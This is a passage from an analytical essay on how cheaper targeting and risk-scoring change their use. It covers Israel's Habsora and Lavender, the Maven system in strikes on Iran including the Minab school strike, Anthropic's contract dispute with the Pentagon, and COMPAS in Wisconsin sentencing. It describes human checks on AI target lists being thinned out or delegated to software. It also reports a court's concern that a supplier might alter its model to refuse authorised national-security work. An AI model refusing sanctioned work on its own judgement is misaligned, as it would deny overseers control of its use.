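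Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested a related argument in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. Critics of armed drones say the weapons create a moral hazard, an insurance term for people taking more risks when somebody else bears the losses. They argue that the American public will support wars it would otherwise refuse if no American pilot can die.

Walsh and Schulzke ran an experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and another 1,202 people recruited online. Participants read a mock news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, to be carried out by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, depending on which version they were randomly given. They then rated their support on a seven-point scale. The odds of giving the strongest support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones in the representative sample, and 35 to 37 per cent lower in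 the online one. Support for drones and for crewed aircraft was about the same, presumably because Americans already thought of bombing as safe for the pilot. Participants expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but they did not expect drones to succeed more often or to kill fewer civilians.

A second experiment tested moral hazard directly. About 1,150 people read that militants were threatening a bridge in Iraq and that American forces planned to help defend it. Half read that the alternatives, such as sending weapons or more Iraqi troops, were unlikely to work, and half read that they were likely to. If drones created a moral hazard, the people who read about drones should have cared less about the alternatives.

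Good alternatives affected support for drones about as much as support for crewed aircraft or ground troops. They reduced the odds of support by about 49 per cent for drones, 37 per cent for crewed aircraft and 55 per cent for ground troops. The gap between drones and ground troops is small enough to be chance.

This is good evidence against moral hazard in public opinion. It is weaker evidence against Stern's argument, which is about presidents and their advisers, because Walsh and Schulzke did not survey officials. People's reactions to one proposed attack also cannot show how many attacks a government will propose.

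Another of their experiments, from 2013, supports both sides in part. It described a planned attack on insurgents in Pakistan. Some participants read that civilians made up only 3 per cent of the people killed in similar drone strikes, while others read about less precise bombing, for which the figure was 35 or 50 per cent. On a scale from 1 (strongly approve) to 4 (strongly disapprove), ratings averaged 2.36 for the drone strike and 3.01 and 3.14 for the less precise attacks. The average for an equally precise attack by crewed aircraft was 2.32, so the pilot's safety does not explain the difference. People were more willing to approve an attack when they expected it to kill fewer civilians, which is also when the law is more likely to permit it.

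All the readers then learned that the attack had killed civilians. Precision had made people more willing to approve the attack, but it also made them more critical of it once they knew about the deaths. Satisfaction with the plan fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among those who had read about the precise drone strike, and barely changed among those who had read about less precise bombing. The drone group also wanted to pay the victims' families slightly more.

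### Accurate strikes that need repeating

Bombing can also grow without any new targets, if each target takes more strikes. In a 2024 article in the *RUSI Journal*, a British defence journal, Fox calls this the "precision paradox". An accurate bomb hits the right building, but the fighters survive or have already left. The attacker strikes again, and each strike adds to the harm to civilians.

Fox's main example is the battle of Mosul, where an American-led coalition and Iraqi forces fought Islamic State from October 2016 to July 2017. Islamic State fighters tunnelled between buildings and moved on when a strike failed to kill them, so the coalition had to find and bomb them again. The battle destroyed more than 40,000 homes. The Pentagon's estimates of civilian deaths range from 320 to 1,400, while several non-governmental organisations estimate 10,000 to 11,000.

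In the invented example, repeated strikes could cancel the benefit of precision. If a guided strike has a one in four chance of achieving its purpose, a target takes four strikes on average, with 3.2 expected deaths, slightly more than the three expected from a single unguided strike. But unguided bombs also fail, usually more often, so the fair comparison is with the number of unguided strikes needed to get the same result.

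Fox calls the paradox a heuristic because he accepts that nobody can rerun Mosul with unguided bombs. Yet he also says that campaigns with guided and unguided bombs do comparable damage, although he has no way to make that comparison. Islamic State's use of human shields and the fighting on the ground make it even harder to tell how much of the destruction came from repeated precision strikes.

### Standards and governments

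Guided bombs very probably harm fewer civilians per strike than unguided ones. They need less explosive and fewer repeat attacks to destroy a given target, and the results of the planned bombing in Iraq also suggest that they spare civilians. Fox and Stern have a stronger argument when they object to how often governments use them.

Precision may also raise the standard that attackers have to meet. The law requires them to do everything feasible to check their targets and take all feasible precautions against civilian harm. Schmitt notes that more is feasible for an air force with better sensors and weapons, although it has no duty to buy them or use them in every attack. Murray adds that civilian deaths became harder to accept as American bombing became more precise. Strikes with high casualty estimates needed Rumsfeld's approval, though no law required this. Schmitt says the United States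 adopted the rule because it knew the world would judge it harshly, given what its weapons could do.

A standard that tightened as fast as the weapons improved would cancel the effect on target lists. If the planners in the invented example had become stricter as quickly as their bombs improved, the list might have stayed at 10 targets, and expected deaths would have fallen from 30 to eight. The effect therefore depends on whether the standard tightens that fast, and the evidence that people care more about civilian deaths doesn't show that it does.

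Bales and Mutschler argue in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* that restraint depends on political systems, not weapons. Democratic governments must answer to voters, courts and a free press. An autocracy can use the same accuracy to hurt civilians on purpose, as Russia does when it hits Ukrainian power stations to cut off heat and light. Their best evidence is a comparison of the Saudi and Emirati air forces under different rules. Between 2015 and 2022, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched over 25,000 air raids on Yemen, more than a third of them against civilian sites. They kept more closely to military targets when they flew against Islamic State in Syria under American control, though the two wars differed in other ways.

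Israel's war in Gaza is harder for Bales and Mutschler to explain, because an elected government has caused immense civilian harm there. They suggest that weakening checks on the Israeli government may be part of the reason. That is possible, but if they count such a case as support for their theory, the theory is difficult to refute.

Bales and Mutschler think guided bombs also influenced which targets the coalition attacked in Yemen. It bombed farms, markets and fishing boats, and they think it would have considered most of these a waste of unguided bombs. Guided bombs made them worth attacking. Schmitt's mechanism covers targets that become lawful as expected harm falls, but deliberate attacks on civilian sites are unlawful however accurate the bomb. In Yemen, guided bombs let governments that were willing to break the law do so more often.

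## AI systems that produce military targets

A team of intelligence officers used to take several days to choose a target for a guided bomb, which limited how long an air force could keep finding new targets. Israel and the United States now use AI for much of this work.

Most software that produces military targets is not an AI agent. Israel's systems recommend targets but don't attack them. The American system, Maven, is closer to being one, because officers can order a strike through it and it includes a language model. Both militaries say that a person reviews every target.

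### Israel's target bank

In past wars the Israeli air force ran out of known targets after a few weeks, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In 2019 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) therefore set up a directorate to prepare a "bank" of targets before the next war. Its hundreds of soldiers and analysts combine drone footage, intercepted messages, public information and records of people's movements.

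In peacetime the IDF's target bank mostly lists command centres, lookout posts and weapons stores belonging to Hamas in Gaza and Hezbollah in Lebanon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023). Staff recheck that these sites are still in military use and that no civilians have moved in.

The directorate's best-known AI system is Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel". According to Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, other programs collect and sort the raw intelligence, and Habsora then recommends a target, such as a fighter, a rocket launcher or a command post. An analyst decides whether to pass it on, and field commanders receive approved targets through a phone app. RUSI adds that the commander can still reject a target and that military lawyers must approve each one.

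Another system, Lavender, deals only with people. In April 2024, the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Their report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

Israeli officials have given different figures for how much faster the work has become. In November 2022 Aviv Kochavi, then the IDF's chief of staff, said the military now identified as many targets in "a month or two" as it once did in a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*. That is six to twelve times as fast. The following spring, the target unit told The Jerusalem Post that it used to find and approve 10 targets in ten days and now managed about 100 in the same time. But in June 2023 Kochavi, by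 then retired, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the military had gone from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, which is 730 times as many.

The first two figures roughly agree. The third may differ partly because it covers only Gaza during the 11-day war of May 2021, but it is still hard to reconcile with the IDF's own count for that war. Kochavi said that the air force attacked half of the 100 daily targets, which would make about 550 strikes over the 11 days. According to Brumfiel, the IDF struck 1,500 targets in 2021, and only around 200 of them came from Habsora. A tenfold increase is probably a safer estimate than a 730-fold one.

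### Who became worth finding

Officers gave The Jerusalem Post a tour of the target unit's headquarters and a long briefing in the spring of 2023. The newspaper concluded, in its own words rather than an officer's, that the tenfold gain "alters the very category of targets" Israeli intelligence can pursue. The unit previously had the capacity to search deeply only for the most important targets, but it could now look for minor ones as well.

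The newspaper gives the example of a junior Hamas member. The unit has only a vague report that he can be found near a small, partly hidden "green and orange wall". In the past nobody would have followed this up, because the chance of finding him was tiny and the unit needed its people to look for senior commanders. Now it could find him without giving up any of its searches for more important people.

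This is the new-task margin from the cost model. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. That comes to between 60 and 120 days of one officer's time per target, and poor leads would take much longer than the average. If the unit had to follow ten such leads to find one junior fighter, finding him might take 600 days or more of officer time. Few commanders would spend that much time on a junior fighter, but some would if it took a tenth as much.

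The rule of proportionality also permits less harm to the people around a junior man than around a senior one, because his death brings a smaller military advantage. The work needed to find him used to protect his family and neighbours as well, just as expensive human labour protected the outsider in the worked example. Once he is easy to find, their safety depends much more on the judgement of the officers and lawyers who review the strike.

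The information is likely to be worse too, because there is a thick file on a senior commander but only one vague report on the man by the wall. After the 2021 war, an American group that promotes military cooperation with Israel found that the IDF had plenty of examples of targets for training its targeting AI but had not kept the ones its analysts rejected. The system therefore had little to teach it what was not a target. Brumfiel could not establish whether the IDF had since fixed this. A system trained this way would tend to flag too many people, and when the leads are weak, an analyst has less evidence for overruling it.

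The briefing took place months before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, so the aims of the war that followed can't explain why the unit had begun to think junior men worth finding. In this case, at least, the unit seems to have gained the capacity to find these men before it decided they were worth finding.

But the unit was describing its own success to a newspaper that praised its "astounding efficiency" and published the account in November 2023, after the war had begun. The article gives no figures for how many junior men the unit looked for, found or attacked. The unit's ability to find these men also does not show that anyone decided to kill them.

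### Review times and civilian limits

Sources told +972 and Local Call that before October 2023, the IDF's list of people it could kill in their homes contained only senior figures, each added after a long approval process. After the Hamas attack, the IDF extended the list to everyone in Hamas's armed wing, whatever their rank. Officers could not research tens of thousands of people by hand, so they relied on Lavender.

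According to the same sources, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. The army at one stage accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it targeted. It sometimes accepted more than 100 for a senior commander.

The IDF denies much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence about people already known to belong to armed groups. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that it does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm.

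Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but they can calculate how much review time matters. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An hour is still a short time in which to decide whether to kill someone, but at that rate the same list would take 37,000 hours, or about 18 working years. Without the shorter review, the army would have needed many more officers or a much shorter list. If the sources are right, Lavender made it easy to produce names, and a weaker check then allowed the army to act on them.

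Easily generated names can also put pressure on the people who check them. Mimran expects analysts under pressure to accept the machine's recommendations, correct or not, because doing so is easier. The IDF says it wants a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and an analyst's, but if the analyst sees Habsora's first, a match may only mean that the analyst agreed with it.

RUSI doubts that Habsora does as much as people think. To create a target by itself, it would have to weigh the reliability of many kinds of intelligence and estimate civilian deaths, which would put it far ahead of any other military's system. Commanders would also want several people to cross-check the result, which would reduce the time saved. RUSI thinks it is more likely that the software finds patterns in the data and people create the targets. It accepts that even this would speed up the work.

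RUSI also argues that the software is not to blame for the civilian deaths, because Israel could choose how much harm to do. It has precision weapons with a wide choice of warheads, watches Gaza closely and estimates the casualties before each strike. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that officers spent 20 seconds on a name, since the IDF can hardly know who is in a building if nobody has properly checked. Still, people set the civilian limits that +972 reported, and the software did not force them to set those limits so high.

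### Other explanations for the bombing of Gaza

By 2 November 2023 Israel had struck more than 11,000 targets in Gaza, about 400 a day. A senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post that AI and hundreds of intelligence staff had produced new targets during the fighting, and that these made up 90 per cent of the targets hit through their work. In earlier wars Israel had run out of targets by that point. The directorate therefore removed a limit on how long Israel could bomb, though the official's figure does not separate the AI's contribution from the staff's.

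The directorate also met a demand that already existed, since the air force had kept running out of targets.

There is also good evidence that a longer list of targets doesn't by itself lead to more bombing. Kochavi described the faster production in November 2022, when the centre had been running for more than three years. He expected to be able to call the two years since the 2021 war among the quietest that Gaza and southern Israel had known, despite a three-day war that August. On Israel's northern front, precision strikes took place every one to three weeks while the list for Lebanon grew from hundreds of targets to thousands, and Israel left most of its targets alone.

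After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in October 2023, Israel's war aim changed to eliminating Hamas as a threat. Brumfiel puts the daily rate of strikes in the new war at more than double that of 2021, when Habsora was already in use. A government with that aim would have bombed heavily without any AI, and perhaps less accurately. +972 and Local Call have even suggested that the bombing drove the use of AI, with the military using Habsora to manufacture targets so that it could keep bombing at an enormous rate. NPR, the American broadcaster that published Brumfiel's article, has not verified this.

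The war aim explains the scale of Israel's bombing better than it explains how Israel could search for so many junior men. An order to target everyone in Hamas's armed wing would have had little effect in 2015, when nobody had the staff to find them. Commanders may have given that order in 2023 because they knew the target unit could carry it out. Kochavi had said a year earlier that faster target production had an "enormous" effect on strategy, but nobody has published a record of how the order came about.

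### The Maven Smart System

*AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes Project Maven as a narrow experiment when the Pentagon launched it in 2017. American drones were filming more footage than analysts could watch, by a wide margin, and the software was meant to pick out objects of interest. Google supplied the first AI but did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, replaced Google.

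The programme's main product is now the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how an officer uses it. Image-recognition software scans live video and draws a yellow box around a possible target. The officer selects the target, and the system ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it by distance, fuel and time. The officer then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

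The system gained its language model in late 2024. Officers can ask the model questions in ordinary English, and it can propose courses of action or look for patterns across thousands of detections. The system also helps with the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months. From that claim, CSIS infers about 80,000 users by May 2026.

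A tool for watching video had become one for planning and ordering attacks. The term "function creep" is slightly misleading here, because the Pentagon appears to have wanted each addition and paid for it. In March 2026 it decided to give the system a permanent place in its budget. The new uses still called for new tests, since recommending a course of action is a very different job from spotting lorries in drone footage.

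Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, has explained why the savings were so large. He said his staff once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If gathering data took no time, the same people could do 33 times as much analysis.

Exercises in 2023 and 2024 came close to measuring how many staff AI can save in targeting. About 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history. The exercises involved no real enemy or civilians, and they showed fewer people doing an existing task rather than AI being given new ones. An army could use the saving to cut about 1,980 staff or to run a hundred such cells.

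### The strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If he was counting targets, the 2003 assault hit more than 500 in its first day without Maven, so CSIS must be using some other comparison.

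Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the United States had never carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and that its wide use of AI seemingly made this possible.

That is plausible for the later weeks, but the first day is weaker evidence. The Pentagon had kept files on Iranian sites for years, and staff can prepare a list of 1,000 targets by hand given enough time, as the far longer list for Iraq in 2003 shows. The pace also fell after the first day, with the total a little over 2,000 by 5 March, which suggests that American forces had worked through a prepared list.

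After three weeks, the rate had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. An old target list is a weaker explanation for that rate, because much of the list would have been used up or out of date. Maven probably helped more at this stage. Klare describes how the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new list within minutes. But each strike also needs a bomb or missile and something to launch it, so the size of American stocks limited the total regardless of the software. Destroying Iran's air defences would also have made later strikes easier. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets American forces would have hit without Maven.

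The figures also do not show new kinds of target. The White House count includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, all kinds that air forces have bombed for generations. These make up less than 40 per cent of the total, so the rest could include something new. So far, though, no known target in Iran resembles the man by the green and orange wall.

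### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, and other counts are higher. The building had once belonged to a military base.

A preliminary American assessment in March found the United States at fault. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Klare reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary account, intelligence maps still showed the site as military and the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts can be true, since people made the error in the maps and other people failed to catch it.

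Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but officials delayed the next step. One official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) reported that the government had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the unreleased review. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of the American reporting, commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

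Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag information that was out of date or inconsistent. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The staff had therefore delegated to Maven a check that, by Palantir's account, was never Palantir's job. The human check could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, because each person could assume that the software was doing it.

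The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role, since the article also lists old intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts among the causes. One of the cuts was to a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent such strikes. A targeting cell using the same database without AI could have made the same mistake. A slower cell might have had time to check a recent photograph, but it might not have done so.

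More strikes lead to more mistakes, even if AI does not make individual strikes less accurate. If one target in 1,000 rests on a mistake this serious, a campaign of 1,300 targets will include about one such mistake, and a campaign of 13,000 will include about 13.

### A supplier that refused

The language model in Maven during these strikes was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its terms restricted their use for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use", as CSIS recounts, but Anthropic refused.

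Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the two restrictions by saying that AI was not yet good enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not yet caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. The second reason follows from the falling cost of surveillance. Lawmakers have little need to forbid reading everyone's records when it would take a huge number of clerks. Once a machine can do it cheaply, "any lawful use" may cover surveillance that only the cost had prevented.

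The restrictions still allowed Claude to be used for targeting, and the Pentagon used it that way through Maven in Iran. Neither restriction limited how many targets Claude could help produce. Anthropic objected to removing the human step from weapons and to a particular new kind of task. The Pentagon's demand does not show that it planned either use, since a customer may want unrestricted access without having a specific use in mind.

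On 27 February, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to reach an agreement, only hours before the bombing of Iran began, notes Duffy, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk", which obliges the Pentagon's suppliers to remove Claude from the products they use in their work for it. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic had sought.

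The courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

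Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

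Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal could constrain the Pentagon while Claude was the only model of its kind on the classified networks, because replacing it took months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that the department will never again depend on a single model. The next supplier that refuses would then have much less power to limit how the military uses AI.

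## COMPAS: a prison-service risk score used in sentencing

The Pentagon wanted and paid for each new use of Maven, but Wisconsin judges got a sentencing tool that nobody had to buy. The state's prison service was already calculating risk scores for its own work, and it attached them to reports that judges read.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a questionnaire and a formula, not an AI agent. People came to use its existing score for different decisions, but it did not increase the number of people sentenced, whereas automation later multiplied welfare debt notices in Australia.

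### What the score was for

Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded the company Northpointe in 1989 and developed COMPAS there. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Some ask whether a parent ever went to prison, or how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. Another asks whether the person agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal". Northpointe keeps the exact calculation secret.

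The results come in two parts. The risk part depends mostly on criminal history. Its three bars, each running from one to ten, show the risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. The needs part covers problems that a programme might help with, such as drug use, housing and unemployment.

Both parts help a probation officer decide how closely to supervise someone and what treatment to offer. Edward Latessa, who wrote a similar tool used in Ohio, told ProPublica that a poor result means the person will need a lot of services on probation or will probably fail. A high score is therefore a reason to give more help when planning supervision, but it can become a reason for prison at sentencing.

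Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges, told ProPublica that the scores are a better guide to probation conditions than to who should go to prison. A man who has molested a child every day for a year might get a low risk score because he has a job, he said, while a drunk might get a high one because he is homeless.

### How the scores reached judges

Wisconsin used a mixture of tools until 2012, when its Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for the whole state. In a presentation that year, Jared Hoy, a department official, compared the system to a "giant correctional pinball machine", with the scores available to officers at every "decision point". One of these points was the presentence report, a confidential file on the defendant that a judge reads before sentencing. After a felony conviction, the department attached the COMPAS results to this report.

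An assessment takes an interview and a records search, but the department needs these anyway to plan supervision. Once the score exists, a judge can reuse it in the time it takes to look at three bars. In the cost model, both the fixed cost and the cost per step are then almost zero.

If an assessment costs $100 and a judge values the score at $5, no court would pay for it, but the judge might well use a score that is already in the file. Reuse therefore leads to uses of very little value, including some that harm the defendant by far more than $5.

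A court system buying a sentencing tool would presumably also want to know whether anyone had tested it for sentencing, but nobody has to ask when an existing score is already in the file. By 2016 Wisconsin had still not completed a statistical check of COMPAS on its own population. New York published a check in 2012, covering more than 16,000 people on probation, and found the tool 71 per cent accurate. A spokeswoman told ProPublica that the aim was to see whether COMPAS fitted the state's probation population, but judges in nearly every county there also received COMPAS results at sentencing.

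Low cost is only part of the explanation, because there was already demand for this kind of information. In 2004 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had urged judges to find out more about a defendant's propensity to cause harm, and the American Bar Association was pressing states to adopt risk assessment. But that demand does not explain why judges got this particular tool. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites later research that found formulas using only two facts about a defendant can predict as well as COMPAS. Wisconsin could not have known that in 2012, but a court looking for a sentencing tool still might not have started with a long questionnaire for planning treatment.

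### The lawnmower case

In February 2013 Paul Zilly came before Judge James Babler in Barron County, Wisconsin, for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for reoffending in general. At the hearing, where Zilly first heard of his score, Babler said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

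His public defender appealed and called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and had wanted to "stay away from the courts", because he was interested in reducing crime, not in punishment. He had "gradually softened" after realising how many decisions courts make, but still disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone.

Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence at the start without COMPAS. By his estimate, the score added six months, half the gap between the recommended year and the two years he first imposed. Decision-makers rarely estimate what they would have done without a score. But Babler's estimate may be unreliable, because he made it nine months later and blaming the score was an easy way to correct a harsh sentence.

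The violence score that alarmed him also predicted poorly in Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica found that only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS had predicted would commit violent crimes did so. It also found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be labelled higher risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe disputes the analysis.

### State v. Loomis

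In August 2013 another Wisconsin judge, Scott Horne, sentenced Eric Loomis. The state accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three bars.

The presentence report carried a warning that the risk scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them. The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that the high scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to eight years and six months in prison, according to ProPublica.

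Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he could not check the formula because it was secret, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. A defence expert added that judges did not know which state's population the tool was comparing him with.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report and could dispute the score itself (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, FindLaw). It also reasoned that the score was only one factor among several, and that accounting for sex made the predictions more accurate.

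The court acknowledged that only probation and parole departments had used tools like COMPAS at first, and that tools designed for corrections staff were now moving to "a sentencing venue governed by different guiding principles". Sentences are also meant to punish and deter, and a prediction of reoffending does not show how much punishment someone deserves. The court called the score "a poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence.

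The court allowed judges to consult the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision is safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

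These rules are hard to separate. A judge who diverts a low-risk offender from prison because of a score has used the score to decide whether to imprison him. If low scores help some defendants stay out of prison, defendants with high scores are at a disadvantage.

The court also required every presentence report containing a COMPAS score to list these limits along with five cautions:

- The company has kept its method of weighing the factors secret.
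- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet checked the tool on a Wisconsin population, and any such tool needs constant monitoring.
- COMPAS "was not developed for use at sentencing".

### Whether cautions can hold back a routine use

Loomis's own case is evidence that the warnings may not work, since his report already contained the most important one. The court answered that Horne had given the score "little or no weight". Horne had said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without it. He may have been right, but he was defending his own decision, and an appeal court has no way to check such a statement, which any judge could make to pass the same test.

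Requiring judges to give independent reasons does not help much either. Horne said he had used COMPAS to corroborate what he saw in Loomis's history. But COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, so when a judge reads a bad record and then finds a high score, the score mostly reflects evidence the judge has already seen.

One concurring judge tried to clarify the rule by saying that courts may consider the score but not rely on it, a difference that exists only in the sentencing judge's mind. Another wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they used it. That judge also complained that the Supreme Court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on how COMPAS works, then repeatedly asked both sides about it and got few answers. A trial judge with a full day of cases is unlikely to learn more about how the tool works.

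Judges also can't tell from the cautions how much to discount a score. A judge who learns that nobody has checked the tool in Wisconsin still doesn't know whether to treat an eight as a seven or a four.

The ruling was good news for equivant, the maker of COMPAS. The company's announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, reported that the state "can continue to use COMPAS to aid judges with sentencing decisions", but also quoted the court's condition that judges use it properly.

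Leaving the score out of the report would probably work better than a warning. ProPublica reported that Wisconsin did this while the Loomis case was pending. A permanent policy could keep the needs assessment, whose use Loomis did not challenge, and omit the three risk bars. A judge who wanted them would have to ask. Asking would again take a little effort, and someone would have to decide that the score was worth having.

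### Function creep and legitimate extension

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, argues that people had used the term "function creep" for years without working out what it meant. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper role of a data-processing system. Each step looks like a small extension of the existing use, but eventually the system serves a different kind of purpose and people have grounds to object. Koops also asks why critics call some expansions function creep rather than innovation. The term is a criticism, and he thinks it serves to call for debate about a change that might otherwise pass without one.

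COMPAS fits most of this definition. Moving from planning someone's treatment to deciding their punishment is a change in kind, and Loomis contested it. The change was imperceptible to some people but not to others. Officials described their plans openly in 2012, and a Wisconsin appeals court approved the use of COMPAS at sentencing in 2015, but Zilly did not know about his score until a judge used it against him.

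Some new uses are legitimate extensions. Finding low-risk people who could safely stay out of prison is close to COMPAS's original purpose, as the words "alternative sanctions" in its name suggest, and the score supplies the prediction of reoffending that this requires. Setting the length of a sentence also requires a judgement about blame, which the score can't provide. Even for a closely related use, someone with the authority should decide openly, test the tool on the people it will affect and give them a way to object. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did decide openly, but only about four years after the statewide launch, and it allowed the use to continue without such a test.

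An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objects that definitions like Koops's treat function creep as an exception. It argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. The COMPAS case suggests that a system can be put to a new use even without that ability. The formula could have stayed the same, because the department only had to send the results to more people.

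### How far judges follow the scores

A score in every file can still change little if judges ignore it, and Virginia provides some of the best evidence on whether they do. Unlike Wisconsin, Virginia designed its tool for sentencing. When the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994, it also set out to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to free up beds. The tool, a short checklist of facts such as age, employment and past convictions, went into use across the state in July 2002. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the front sheet of the judge's paperwork had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

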